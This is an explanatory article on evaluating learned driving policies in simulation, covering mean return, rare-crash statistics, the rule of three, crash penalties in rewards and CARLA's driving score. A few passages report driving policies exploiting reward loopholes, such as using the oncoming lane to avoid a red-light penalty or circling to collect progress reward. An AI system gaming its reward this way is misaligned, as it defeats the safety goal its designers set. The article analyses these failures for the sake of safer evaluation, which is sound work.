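# Average return and rare crashes: judging learned driving policies in simulation

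## Learned driving policies, simulators and return

A learned driving policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, or into a short planned path for a separate controller to follow. Developers fit it to examples of human driving or train it by trial and error in simulation, rather than writing its rules by hand. Crashes in simulation do no damage, and a computer can simulate years of driving in an hour. Developers also do much of their testing in simulation. They usually score each short drive by adding points for progress and subtracting points for mistakes, then average the scores over thousands of drives.

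A policy's average return can rise while the policy becomes more dangerous, because severe crashes are rare, a scoring rule may penalize them only lightly, and a test of a few thousand drives may contain none. Whether that has happened in a given case depends on what the simulator runs and what its users count.

### How a policy learns to drive

Some policies, such as those in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), drive from camera images. Many research policies skip perception and instead receive a clean list of nearby objects and road lines. Simulation then takes far less computation because the simulator doesn't have to render images.

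Imitation is the most direct way to train either sort. Developers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until it gives high probability to what the human did next. This method needs no definition of good driving, but the network's small errors carry the car into positions the recorded drivers were never in, and the recordings don't show how to recover from them.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward, a number that the simulator returns after each action. The policy tries different actions, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of those that turned out better than expected. This takes a great deal of simulated driving, which has to include other road users.

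In self-play training, copies of the policy also drive the other cars. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the appeal is that the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder situations. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled every road user in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, for 1.6 billion km in total, with no human driving data. They also varied the reward from agent to agent, so traffic included cautious drivers, drivers who ran red lights and a few who would drive against the flow of traffic.

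Self-play does not tie a policy's habits to human ones, though, so cars that meet only copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work among the copies but fail among people. To address this, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combined self-play with imitation. They first trained an imitation policy on as little as 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for straying from it.

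### One episode, step by step

An episode is one simulated drive, from its starting conditions to its end. The set-up that Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used is about as simple as they come:

1. The simulator loads a nine-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of real traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. It places the cars where the recording starts and makes each car's recorded end point its goal.
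2. Each car's policy receives an observation: its own state and goal, up to 200 points of road within 50 metres, and the relative positions and speeds of the other cars in range. It gets the present instant only, with no memory of earlier ones.
3. The policy picks an action, one of 7 accelerations combined with one of 13 steering angles, so 91 choices in all.
4. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second. Here the other cars are running the same policy and choose their own actions in the same tick.
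5. The simulator pays the reward: +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −0.75 for a collision or for touching the road edge, and 0 otherwise.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the car reaches its goal, at which point the simulator removes it, or until 91 steps have passed.

After a crash in this episode, the car drives on and can collect further penalties or still reach its goal. In *Comfort by Construction* (2026), by contrast, the simulator removes a car as soon as it collides or leaves the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, ended the drive after a collision only for cars whose randomly drawn collision penalty was high. The rule matters because a car removed after a crash also loses every reward it might have earned afterwards.

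### Return and mean return

The return G of an episode with n steps is the sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Under the rewards just listed, a clean arrival has a return of 1. An arrival after one penalised collision has a return of 0.25, and a car that touches nothing but runs out of time gets 0. The mean return over m episodes is

mean return = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₘ) / m

and it estimates the policy's expected return over whatever collection of situations the episodes came from. Change the collection and the mean changes, even if the policy does not.

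Training usually uses a discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a goal reached after nine seconds is worth about 0.4 times as much as one reached immediately, so training favors policies that reach the goal quickly. The pure self-play cars of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues show this effect, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the cars anchored to human data.

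### Open loop, closed loop and the other cars

All of this is closed-loop simulation, meaning that the policy's actions change what happens next. Open-loop evaluation takes less computation. A program compares the policy's planned path or chosen action with what a recorded driver did, then moves to the next recorded moment regardless of what the policy chose.

A policy that usually chooses actions close to a human's can still fail often when it drives the car. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues compared their imitation policies' actions with a human's and also let the policies drive. The policy trained on 30 hours of driving chose actions within five steps of the human's, on a finely divided scale, 94.9% of the time. When it drove the car, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 66.6% of drives. For the policy trained on 30 minutes, the figures were 87.3% and 37.1%.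 A nine-second drive contains about 90 decisions, and each error changes the position from which the car makes its next decision.

Even when a simulation runs the tested car in closed loop, the other road users, called traffic agents, may not react to it. These agents can be replayed or reactive. Replayed agents follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Their behaviour is real human behaviour, but if the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may hit it. Reactive agents respond to the tested car, using either a fixed rule or a learned model.

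The usual fixed rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In 2000, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to reproduce jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²]

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would drive at on an empty road, s the actual gap and g the target gap. The target gap grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. The exponent is usually set to 4. At half of v₀ on an empty road, an IDM car accelerates at 94% of its maximum. If the gap shrinks to half of g, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at about three times a.

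The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a single-lane model with no steering, so each simulator has to supply a path. In nuPlan the IDM cars follow the lane centre, and in Waymax they follow the recorded drivers' paths. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, object that such traffic is predictable, cooperative and uniform, and that a policy can do well simply by adapting to it.

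One paper tested a self-play policy on 1,000 crowded scenes, where it scored 59.5 out of 100 among other self-play agents, 46.7 among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 38.8 among replayed cars. The paper attributes the lower scores to overfitting, but a rule-based planner that had never trained against any traffic also dropped, from 29.1 to 24.0, when IDM cars replaced the self-play agents, so some traffic is simply harder to drive in. The collision rates are better evidence of overfitting. Throughout training, the policy's at-fault collision rate was near zero against self-play traffic and roughly ten times higher against IDM traffic.

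### The simulators

Five names come up repeatedly in this field, and each leaves out something different.

- CARLA simulates synthetic towns with realistic camera images and staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. It has no recorded human traffic, and it runs too slowly for the largest training runs. Its driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions.
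- Bench2Drive is a test suite of short CARLA routes, each set around one kind of situation, for policies that drive from sensor data. It shares CARLA's synthetic towns and scripted traffic.
- nuPlan starts from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and offers an open-loop test, a closed-loop test with replayed traffic and a closed-loop test with IDM cars. Even in the IDM version its pedestrians only replay their recorded paths, and its score ignores red-light violations.
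- Waymax runs eight-second scenes from the Waymo dataset, with replayed or IDM traffic. It represents the world as objects and lanes, with no camera images.
- PufferDrive runs nine-second Waymo scenes as a flat, bird's-eye view, at hundreds of thousands of steps per second. It leaves out camera images and does not hide objects behind one another. *Pictura* (2026) extends it with a rendered view from each road user's own position.

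### What counts as a failure

A failure can be defined as any collision, an at-fault collision, a departure from the road or a crash likely to injure someone. Changing the definition can affect a result more than a year of engineering work might.

When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their Gigaflow policy through 44,097 Waymax scenes, it had 187 collisions, or one in every 236 scenes. They reviewed all 187 and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested vehicle, and 41.7% to scenes that began with the vehicle already overlapping something, typically a pedestrian. That left five avoidable collisions that were the policy's fault, or one in about 8,800 scenes. Excluding scenes that start in a collision is hard to dispute, but whether a better driver could have avoided a collision is a matter of judgement, and the policy's own developers made that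 judgement.

Written rules for fault remove some of that discretion, but the rules differ. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues blamed the tested car when the other vehicle was in front and the tested car was moving towards it. Distelzweig and colleagues added separate rules for stationary cars and lane changes, and counted every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault. The Gigaflow review excused several nuPlan collisions in which a replayed pedestrian walked into the car.

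The definition can even reverse a ranking. These are failure rates that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report for two policies on the same 10,000 scenes with replayed traffic:

| Failure | Pure self-play | Self-play plus 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Using human data cuts at-fault collisions to a third but all collisions by only a quarter, and it seems to make departures from the road more common. The two policies reach the goal without any collision or departure in almost the same share of drives (96.7% and 96.8%).

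These simulators do not model bodies, so researchers estimate injury risk from the change in a vehicle's velocity at impact (Δv). They treat the risk of serious injury as rising substantially above 15 mph (6.7 m/s). By that measure, 23.3% of the pure self-play policy's at-fault collisions were severe, compared with 2.0% for the human-anchored policy. But the human-anchored policy had only 62 at-fault collisions, so 2.0% amounts to about one crash.

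Δv also depends on whose velocity one measures. Under the formula in that paper, a 1,500 kg car that hits an identical car at a closing speed of 10 m/s has a Δv of 5.5 m/s. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed, its own Δv is about 0.5 m/s, similar to that of a light bump in a parking lot, even though the pedestrian could die.

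## Why a rare crash barely moves an average

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, a policy's mean return can hide how often it crashes. A made-up example with two policies can show this.

### Policy A and policy B

Both policies drive 1 km episodes. Policy A earns a return of 95 on a clean episode and crashes once in a million episodes. Policy B drives a little faster and earns 96 on a clean episode, but it crashes once in a thousand. An episode with a crash returns −100 for either policy.

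If a policy crashes with probability p, its expected return is

expected return = (1 − p) · clean return + p · crash return

The average return is 95.0 for A and 0.999 × 96 − 0.001 × 100, or 95.8, for B. B therefore has the higher average even though it crashes a thousand times as often. A crash lowers B's return by 196 points compared with a clean drive, but averaged over a thousand episodes that is about 0.2 points per episode, while B's faster driving adds a full point in almost every episode.

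A would have the higher average return only if a crash by B returned about −905 or worse. B crashes about once in a thousand episodes and gains about a thousand points on A between crashes, so a single crash would have to cancel that entire gain.

| Return for a crash | Mean return of A | Mean return of B | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 95.0 | 95.8 | B |
| −905 | 95.0 | 95.0 | tie |
| −10,000 | 95.0 | 85.9 | A |
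| −1,000,000 | 94.0 | −904.1 | A |

The crash penalty needed to rank A above B also depends on how safe the policies already are. If B crashed once in 100,000 episodes, still ten times as often as A, a crash would have to return about −111,000 before A had the higher average. A penalty that developers tuned on crash-prone early policies can therefore stop affecting the ranking as the policies improve.

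In the bottom row, a crash returns −1,000,000. If B is tested on 500 episodes, there is a 61% chance that it never crashes and gets a mean of 96, its best possible score. If B crashes once, the mean is about −1,904, and more crashes lower it further. A 500-episode test therefore cannot produce B's true mean of −904.

### Four separate faults

Several different things can be wrong with a score like B's, and fixing one of them does nothing for the others.

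The score may give a crash the wrong weight. This is the problem when a crash returns −100, and more testing makes it worse because it measures the wrong quantity more accurately. With 500 episodes each, B outscores A about 99% of the time, and with 100,000 episodes each, it practically always does.

The test may be too small to include a crash. A crash penalty of −1,000,000 is large enough to rank A first, but it has no effect if nothing crashes during the test. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who tried to learn Powerball's payouts from a million tickets would probably never see a million-dollar prize, even though the big prizes are why people play.

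The average may be the wrong summary. With the original crash penalty of −100, B has the same mean return as an imaginary policy that earns exactly 95.8 every time and never crashes. Someone might still prefer the policy that never crashes, because they think a few seconds saved for many passengers cannot make up for one person's injury. They would need a limit on crashes or a measure of the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over only the worst few percent of cases.

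The difference between A and B was hidden by adding crashes and speed into one number, not by averaging. A crash rate is also an average, the mean of a score that is 1 for each episode with a crash and 0 for each episode without one. A's crash rate is 0.000001 and B's is 0.001, which correctly ranks A as safer. But a crash rate has a similar weakness, because it counts a scraped bumper and a death as one crash each.

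Finally, the simulator may never produce the situation in which a policy crashes. The policy's crash probability in simulation is then zero, and neither a larger crash penalty nor a longer test will reveal the problem. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* never encountered a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic light, because Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues left all of them out. Changing the traffic can be enough to reveal crashes that a test missed. One policy that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained with 30 hours of human data had a collision rate of 0.0% among copies of itself and 1.4% among replayed human drivers. It was at fault in a collision in 0.8% of the drives with replayed traffic.

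### How many clean episodes are enough

The size of the test is the one fault of the four that simple arithmetic can settle. If each episode contains a crash with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that n episodes are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For B and 500 episodes, that is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61. The same formula gives a bound on p after a clean test. Ask how large p would have to be for a clean run of n episodes to be a one-in-twenty fluke:

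(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is that after n clean episodes, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 500 clean episodes show only that a policy crashes in fewer than 0.6% of episodes, which doesn't rule out B's true rate of 0.1%. Ruling out a crash rate as high as B's takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and showing that a policy is as safe as A takes 3 million. A single crash in n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

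The rule assumes that the policy doesn't change during testing and that the episodes are independent draws from the situations the tester cares about. Engineers who find a crash, retrain and resume testing have a new policy, so strictly speaking they have to start counting again. They also learn less from ten thousand scenes at the same few intersections than from ten thousand unrelated ones.

When crashes do turn up, the obvious estimate of p is the number of crashes divided by n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing that by p gives the relative error:

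relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of crashes, precision depends on how many crashes the test contains, regardless of the number of episodes. A relative error of 10% requires a hundred crashes, which means 100,000 episodes for B and 100 million for A. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed five avoidable collisions to their Gigaflow policy in more than 44,000 scenes, which is enough to estimate its rate only to within about 45%. Comparing safe policies with each other is harder still, and in a DeepMind test random sampling could not rank 36 of 50 policies.

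### A real policy and human drivers

Many published policies crash far more often than B, so B is not an unrealistically bad example. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues tested their policy on 10,000 scenes that it had not trained on. On average, 99.81% of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road or touched its edge. The statistical errors in these rates are small, about 0.03 percentage points for collisions.

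These figures make the policy look slightly better than it is, because they include cars that started right next to their goals and had almost nothing to do. Among cars that had to travel more than two metres, the collision rate was 0.5% and the off-road rate 0.6%. A scene lasts nine seconds, so 0.5% means one collision per 200 drives, or one every 30 minutes, which matches the paper's estimate. At an assumed speed of 25 mph, a car covers a sixteenth of a mile in nine seconds, so the policy collides about once every 12.5 miles. If road departures are included, it has an incident roughly every 6 miles.

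Human crash rates depend heavily on which crashes are counted. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), which relies on police reports, puts the total at 6.18 million crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or one per 533,000 miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual driver is in a police-reported crash more often, perhaps every 300,000 miles. According to NHTSA estimates cited by Waymo, 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported.

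A simulator, on the other hand, records every contact. The closest human comparison is a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, led by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) with General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise. To get a crash rate for dense city streets, the researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of driving in instrumented cars, mostly excluding roads with limits above 35 mph. National statistics can't supply this rate, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), because they record the type of road where a crash happened but not how many miles people drive on that type of road. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash of any kind per 15,414 miles and one with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. Cruise stood to gain from a high human crash rate because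 it planned to compare its own cars with the human drivers. The injury-risk rate is based on 66 crashes, which gives a relative error of 12% by the formula above.

| Driver and event | Miles per event | Kilometres per event |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated policy, collision or road departure | 6 | 9 |
| Simulated policy, any collision | 12.5 | 20 |
| San Francisco ride-hail driver, any crash | 15,414 | 24,800 |
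| San Francisco ride-hail driver, crash with meaningful injury risk | 85,027 | 137,000 |
| All US driving, police-reported crash | 533,000 | 858,000 |
| All US driving, crash with a non-fatal injury | 2.0 million | 3.2 million |
| All US driving, one death | 84 million | 135 million |

The simulated policy collides about 1,200 times as often per mile as the ride-hail drivers. Policy B, which crashes every 1,000 km, would crash one-fiftieth as often as the simulated policy but still 25 times as often as the drivers. These comparisons would not change much if the assumed speed were off by a factor of two. Location makes a surprisingly large difference. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

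Ten thousand scenes were enough to measure a policy that crashes every half hour, but they would be far too few for a good policy. A car that matched the crash rate of the San Francisco ride-hail drivers would crash about once in 247,000 nine-second drives, so it would have a 96% chance of completing 10,000 drives without a crash. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 740,000 drives without a crash to show that a policy had reached that rate.

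The average also doesn't show where a policy fails. At least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 scenes, nearly 9%. The worst failures were in roundabouts, at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues also built 13 scenes in which the cars' goals were behind them, as they were for only a percent or two of the cars in the training data. The share of cars reaching their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and collisions rose from none to 10%. Only 27 cars took part, so these percentages are rough. But if such goals made up 1% of a test, a drop this large would lower the overall success rate by less than half a percentage point.

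### Proving safety by driving

The same arithmetic applies to real cars, with miles in place of episodes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It uses the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

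A fleet that does have deaths needs much longer. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock calculate that one has to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. To show that it is better than human drivers, the distance is

n = λ · ((z₁ + z₂)/(h − λ))²

where h is the human death rate per mile, λ is the fleet's true rate, and z₁ and z₂ are constants that fix the chances of a false alarm and of a missed improvement. If the fleet is 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles give it an even chance of proving so, and 11 billion give it an 80% chance. Because the difference h − λ is squared in the denominator, small improvements are nearly impossible to demonstrate. A fleet that was 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

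| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that, for deaths and injuries at least, developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They also thought their own numbers were optimistic, because they treated the human rate as fixed and known. Their benchmark is still fairly close to the actual fatality rate, which was 1.19 in 2024. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate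 of 1.10 for 2025.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the shortest of the distances for deaths. That is ample for injuries, and Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It is still very little for deaths, since the national rate implies only about three over that distance. Waymo also drove most of these miles after its taxi service had started, so they could not have been the evidence for starting it. It has kept changing its software too, so no single version has driven the whole distance.

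An 11-billion-mile test is feasible in simulation, given enough computing time. Gigaflow's training alone covered about a billion miles. But the test would only establish the crash rate in the simulator, which may not represent real driving accurately.

### What rarity does to training

Rare crashes are hard to learn from as well as hard to measure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. Dangerous events are so uncommon, and can arise from so many combinations of weather, roads and behaviour, that most driving data contains almost no information about them. The problem gets worse as a policy becomes safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

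Their argument is about gradients. At each training step, a program takes a batch of data and works out, for every example in it, how a small change to each of the network's parameters would change the objective. It averages these contributions, and the average, called the gradient estimate, determines how it adjusts the network. Liu and Feng divide the data into safety-critical events and ordinary driving, and assume that the ordinary contributions average out to zero. Each ordinary example still pushes the parameters one way or the other, so together they add noise and no information. If the program replaced all of them with zeros, the expected gradient would stay the same and the noise would shrink:

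variance using all data ≥ 10ʳ · variance using critical events only

Here r = −log₁₀(p), where p is now the share of the data that is safety-critical. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6, and using all the data makes the variance at least a million times larger.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but it is exponential only in r, the base-10 logarithm of 1/p. A tenfold drop in p means a tenfold rise in variance, much as it means ten times as many episodes when measuring a crash rate. The bound also assumes that critical and ordinary examples typically contribute the same amount. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Later, a crash with a heavy penalty will probably contribute much more than a quiet stretch of road, and then the factor of 1/p overstates the difference.

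Even so, a policy can't learn from crashes that never happen in training. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues updated their network after every 524,288 steps of driving, or about 5,800 full-length drives. At a collision rate of 0.5%, each update would include about 29 collisions. If the policy became as safe as A, with one crash in a million drives, it would crash about once every 170 updates, or about 11 times in a training run of a billion steps. The updates without a crash would reward it for driving a little faster.

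Liu and Feng (2022) warned in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their argument, that training on crashes alone may not work, because the policy also needs near misses in which it avoided the crash. Without them, it has penalties to learn from but no examples of what to do instead. Most of a crash recording isn't useful, because the seconds before anything goes wrong are ordinary driving. Perception data is similarly imbalanced. Liu and Feng estimate that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle about a thousand to one.

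They also argue that only the rarity of dangerous events matters, and not whether they form a "long tail", meaning a great many different kinds of event that are each very unlikely. This seems right for measurement, since the rule of three depends only on the total crash probability. But it seems wrong for repair, and Koopman puts the long tail at the centre of the problem. Suppose B's one crash in a thousand always has the same cause, such as misjudging a merging truck. Engineers could then prevent all of B's crashes by fixing that cause. If the crashes instead come from a thousand unrelated causes, each with a probability of one in a million, B's crash rate is the same, but fixing one cause removes only a thousandth of the risk.

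## How rewards and benchmark scores price a crash

Any formula that combines progress and collisions into one number determines how much progress offsets a collision. If each kilometre earns one point and each collision loses ten, a policy that drives eleven more kilometres but has one more collision gets a higher score. Papers seldom state this figure, but a reader can calculate it from the formula.

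### Crashing compared with staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how published reward functions rank a crash against not driving at all. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten described its learning problem in full, so they asked the papers' authors for the missing details. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return, though almost anyone would prefer the parked car.

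This happens whenever half a route's worth of progress earns more than a collision costs. The two rewards that passed then faced a harder test, which adds a third drive, one that arrives safely. There is some probability p of arriving at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive, and p is the indifference point. Solving for it gives

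p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

Suppose that arriving adds 1 to the reward, a crash subtracts 0.75 and ends the drive, and a parked car gets 0. A policy that arrived in 43% of its drives (0.75/1.75) and crashed in the other 57% would then do as well as a parked car. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used these reward values, but their cars keep driving after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then arrives still does better than a parked one.

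Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into a distance, so that they could compare it with human driving:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) · route length

There are p/(1 − p) completed drives for every crash, and the crashed drive adds half a route. In the example, that gives 1.25 route lengths between collisions. The human crash rate is police-reported collisions per kilometre among American drivers. A rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old multiplies that age group's crash rate by 37. Under all nine rewards, a policy could crash more often than the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car, and under the strictest it could crash 2,000 times as often as the teenager.

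One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards. Unreported collisions also make the human drivers look safer than they are, but not by nearly enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

The way researchers chose these rewards helps to explain the result. Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had done it, and all eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way worked for training policies that still crashed a lot. Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded a style of driving as well as its results. One penalised lane changes, for example, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

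### Pricing severity, and pricing delay

Those rewards date from 2021 or earlier. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many later papers still used the simplest kind of penalty, a fixed amount for any collision, however severe. Some papers instead charged more for hitting a person than for hitting an object, and others made the penalty grow with speed. One version is

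penalty = x · (v² + 0.5)

where v is the car's speed and x is a constant. With v in metres per second, a collision at 10 m/s costs 67 times as much as one at 1 m/s. Squaring the speed makes sense physically, since a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed.

Whether a collision penalty deters crashes also depends on the penalty for waiting. Many rewards subtract a little at each time step to discourage dawdling. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car behind a stationary obstacle may then score higher by driving into it. If the reward subtracts 0.01 every tenth of a second and 1 for a collision, waiting more than ten seconds loses more reward than crashing.

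### A reward from 2026

The reward that Sisask and colleagues used in their self-play experiments is better than most older ones. A car gains 0.25 for each waypoint, and at the speed limit it reaches one about every five seconds. A collision with another vehicle subtracts C · (1 + 0.1v), where C is a number between 0 and 1 that the simulator draws at random for each car. Sisask and colleagues set C to 1 for evaluation.

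At that setting, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 from the reward, as much as the car gains from eight waypoints, or 40 seconds of driving. The crash also ends the drive, so the car loses future reward, whose value depends on the discount factor γ. With ten steps a second, continuing to reach waypoints at the same rate is worth about 0.5 if γ is 0.99 and about 5 if γ is 0.999. The total loss from the crash is then equivalent to the reward from 50 seconds of driving in the first case and 140 seconds in the second.

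This reward passes the test that seven older ones failed. On a route of eight waypoints, a car that crashes halfway at 10 m/s gets 4 × 0.25 − 2 = −1, a parked car gets roughly 0 and a car that arrives gets 2. But the indifference point is only one third, meaning that driving scores the same as parking if the car arrives on one trip in three and crashes halfway on the others. That is one collision per route length, which at 10 m/s is 400 metres. The future reward lost in a crash doesn't affect this comparison, because a parked car has none.

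A trained policy usually chooses between driving a little faster and a little slower, rather than between driving and parking, and the size of the crash penalty matters more in that choice. The San Francisco ride-hail drivers crashed once in 15,414 miles, which takes about 617 hours at 25 mph. A habit that saved 1% of that time would save a little over six hours. At 140 seconds per crash, that saving would offset about 160 extra crashes, which is how policy B outscored policy A.

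The amount of reward lost in a crash determines which precautions are worth taking. Under this reward, avoiding a crash is still worthwhile if it takes only a second or two, but slowing every drive by 1% to prevent one crash in 600 hours is not. The calculation doesn't predict how often a policy trained on this reward will crash.

A crash penalty also works only if the simulator applies it when it should. Knox and colleagues recommend watching trained policies for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect progress rewards repeatedly. Sisask and colleagues found a loophole in their own policy. It sometimes used the oncoming lane to get around a red light, because the line that triggered the penalty covered only the car's own lane.

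### Why not just raise the penalty?

The standard objection to a very large crash penalty is that the policy learns not to move. Early in training it crashes constantly, so parking is its best option, and a parked car gathers no experience to learn from.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that arriving earns 1, a crash costs K and parking earns 0. A policy that crashes in a share q of its drives gains from driving only if

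K < (1 − q)/q

Suppose a policy earns 1 for a completed drive, loses K for a crash and gets 0 for parking. A beginner that crashes in half its drives will park if K is above 1. A policy that crashes in one drive in 200 will keep driving until K reaches 199, and for one that crashes once in a million drives, the threshold is almost a million. A penalty low enough to keep the beginner driving is therefore too low to affect whether the safer policies drive.

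Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem, and that designers shouldn't solve it by changing the objective. The reward should reflect how much risk is acceptable on the road, which doesn't depend on how well the current policy drives. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a reduced penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

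That seems right, and it means a low penalty at the start of training doesn't justify a low penalty at the end. But Knox and colleagues propose this schedule without testing it, and it doesn't address the curse of rarity.

### The driving score

Benchmark scores have exchange rates too, and they affect which policies researchers publish and build on. The most common one for policies that drive from cameras or other sensors is CARLA's driving score. For a single route it is

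driving score = R · P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1. The benchmark then averages the results over all routes. *LangProp* (2024) lists the numbers:

| Infraction | Multiplier | Score for a completed route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 50 |
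| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 80 |

Some of these penalties are odd. Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. The penalty for a collision doesn't depend on the speed at impact. Each further collision removes fewer points than the one before, because the penalty is a share of the remaining score. The first collision with a vehicle removes 40 points, the second 24 and the third about 14.

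The score also gives no credit for stopping correctly. Suppose something blocks the road 40% of the way along a route. A car that stops there gets 40, while a car that pushes past, touching one vehicle, and finishes the route gets 60. Stopping scores higher only if the blockage comes after the 60% mark, or after the halfway mark if the obstacle is a pedestrian. Waiting for help doesn't solve this, because the route ends when the time runs out (*SimLingo*, 2025).

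On long routes the same formula has the opposite fault. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that a car could raise its score by giving up early. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car completes, and I the combined penalty multiplier that it picks up per kilometre. Then the expected score is roughly

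100 · x · I^(L·x)

Progress raises the score in proportion to x, the fraction of the route completed, but infractions shrink it exponentially. If infractions multiply the score by a factor I for each kilometre driven, the score on a route of L kilometres peaks at x = −1/(L · ln I). For routes of about 10.3 km, the peak comes before the end of the route whenever I is below 0.907, which corresponds to about one collision with a vehicle every 5 km.

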